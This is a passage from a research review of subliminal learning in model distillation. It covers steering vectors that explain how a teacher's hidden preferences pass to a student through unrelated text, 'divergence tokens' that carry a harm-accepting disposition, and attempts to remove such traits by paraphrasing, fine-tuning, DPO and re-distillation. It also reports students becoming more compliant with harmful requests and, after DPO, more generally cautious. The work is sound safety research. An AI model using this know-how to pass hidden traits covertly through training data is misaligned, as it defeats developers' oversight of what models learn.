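Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's internal activity on a prompt *x*, *h<sub>S</sub>* is the trained student's, and *s* is an instruction such as "You love cats." The first vector is the average effect of the instruction on the teacher, and the second is the average effect of training on the student. As training went on, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's.

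Blank and colleagues then tested whether the vectors cause the transfer. Adding the student's vector to the original model gave it much of the preference without training. Undoing the student's change in that direction removed over half of the behavior. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The method also predicted which animal preferences would transfer. In one model, the four preferences whose vectors had no effect on the original model didn't pass to students.

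This would explain why unrelated models transfer less, since they represent the same ideas differently. But Dubiński and colleagues found that one vector can't reproduce everything a student learns. They trained a vector directly on the random-network task, and it scored 0.39 on familiar inputs, about the same as the student's 0.38. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's to 0.29.

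Researchers also disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Blank and colleagues found none when they trained all of a model's parameters, or when they used a basic optimizer that doesn't adjust the step size for each parameter. Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the parameters with such an optimizer. A steering vector probably describes the transfer of simple preferences between closely related models well, but it seems too limited to describe the transfer of complex skills. The harm-avoidance results across model families still need an explanation.

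### Which tokens carry the preference

Tang and Yen searched the science answers for *divergence tokens*, which are positions where two teachers with different dispositions would choose different next tokens given the same prefix. They counted a position only if the teacher that wrote the answer would have chosen the token written there.

Only about 2% of tokens were divergence tokens, and most of those were ordinary words or punctuation. The word "how" was a divergence token 35% of the time it appeared in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Searching for a list of suspicious words therefore wouldn't find these tokens.

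The researchers retrained the students without counting these positions in the loss. The table shows the difference in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers, in percentage points:

| Tokens left out | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Same number of randomly chosen tokens | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Leaving out divergence tokens helped Granite a lot without a significant loss of accuracy on science questions. Its gap was 9.5 points, well below the 16.7 to 23.5 points across repeated runs of ordinary training with different random settings. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less certain, because its gap of 19.6 points is within the range for ordinary training, 18.7 to 27.7.

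This remedy is hard to use because it requires a second teacher with a different disposition. A developer who doesn't know about a trait can't easily build a teacher without it. The test also used answers the teachers wrote, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the same kind of token would work when the student writes the text.

### What remains after attempts to remove it

A student can pick up the teacher's habits even when another model has paraphrased the teacher's answers. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models paraphrase the answers, then trained all three students on each version. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often. After one model's paraphrasing, 63 to 66% of the words from divergence positions were divergence tokens again.

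Paraphrasing the teacher's answers also had side effects. After training on answers paraphrased by Ministral, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm about 10 points less often than before training, even though the original answers came from the harm-avoiding teacher.

Further training after distillation had mixed results. The researchers tried fine-tuning on safe answers and DPO on general safety preferences. These are the rates of harm avoidance:

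| Student | Teacher | After distillation | Then fine-tuning | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 3.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 3.5% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 7.6% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 4.1% | 65.5% |

Each fine-tuning or DPO figure comes from training that started with the distilled student, not with the model in the previous column. Fine-tuning on safe answers backfired badly, and it also made the students comply with at least 60% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 21% or less. DPO raised harm avoidance in every case, but the difference between the teachers only shrank, from about 17 points to 7 for Granite and from about 15 to just 13 for Qwen2.5-7B.

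Whether DPO succeeded depends on the goal. After DPO, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than the original teacher's student had before DPO, which may be good enough for a developer who wants a safer model. But it also became more reluctant to accept losses that affected only property, so part of the improvement was general caution.

ADPA's subtraction might prevent some unintended transfer. If a teacher favored owls equally before and after preference tuning, most of that preference would cancel out of the scores. Ordinary on-policy distillation has no such subtraction. But ADPA would still pass on side effects of the preference tuning itself, and AlignDistil could amplify them. ADPA+ also begins by copying the aligned teacher's distributions, which could transfer the preference for owls anyway. The experiments on subliminal learning didn't test any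 of these methods.

The most successful repair was to distill again from a safe teacher. Askin and colleagues started with students they had trained to give harmful answers, then distilled from a safe teacher on everyday prompts, using each of their three methods. All three brought the rate of misaligned answers close to the original model's, including the one in which the teacher only scored the student's own tokens. The students had been safe before their harmful fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to repair. This repair also requires a teacher without the unwanted trait, and a developer who had one would probably have used it from the start.
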